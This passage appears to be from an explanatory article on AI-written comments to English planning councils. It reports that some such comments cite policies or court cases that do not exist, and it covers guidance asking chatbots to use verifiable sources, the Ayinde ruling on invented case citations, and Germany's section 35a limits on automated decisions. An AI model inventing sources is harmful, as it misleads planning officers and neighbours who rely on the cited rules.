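Invented sources are a more serious problem. The Planning Advisory Service's *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations* reports that English councils are receiving more AI-written comments, some of which are too long and cite policies or court cases that do not exist. The service addresses its guidelines to both AI systems and the companies that run them, though the companies are not obliged to comply. It asks chatbots to use only verifiable sources, admit when they can't confirm a policy, and keep comments on an application to between 800 and 1,000 words.

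A letter that cites an invented policy can still raise a point the planning officer has to consider. For example, a neighbour may cite a fictitious rule on daylight but be right that a wall would darken her kitchen. If the council's own tool summarises the letter, it might carry the fictitious rule into the draft report. Ordinary software could reduce this risk by checking each cited policy against the council's published plan.

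Courts already hold lawyers responsible for citing invented cases. In *Ayinde* (2025), which arose partly from a homelessness claim against a London council, the High Court warned that lawyers who do so could face sanctions, including contempt proceedings in serious cases. Most neighbours have no lawyer and no professional duty to check their sources, so planning officers have to find any invented ones in their letters.

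### The German rule

Section 35a of Germany's federal Administrative Procedure Act allows an authority to fully automate an official decision only if legislation permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. The German states regulate building permits, and most of them have a similar rule.

German authorities must grant a building permit if the project complies with the relevant public law, so they have less freedom than an English council to weigh harm against benefits. But some of the rules need interpretation. For example, in a built-up area without a detailed plan, a new building must fit in with its surroundings.

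An English version of section 35a could let software confirm that a single-storey extension is within the 3-metre limit. An officer would still have to decide whether its materials look similar enough to those of the house, and whether a taller wall would be overbearing from a neighbour's kitchen.
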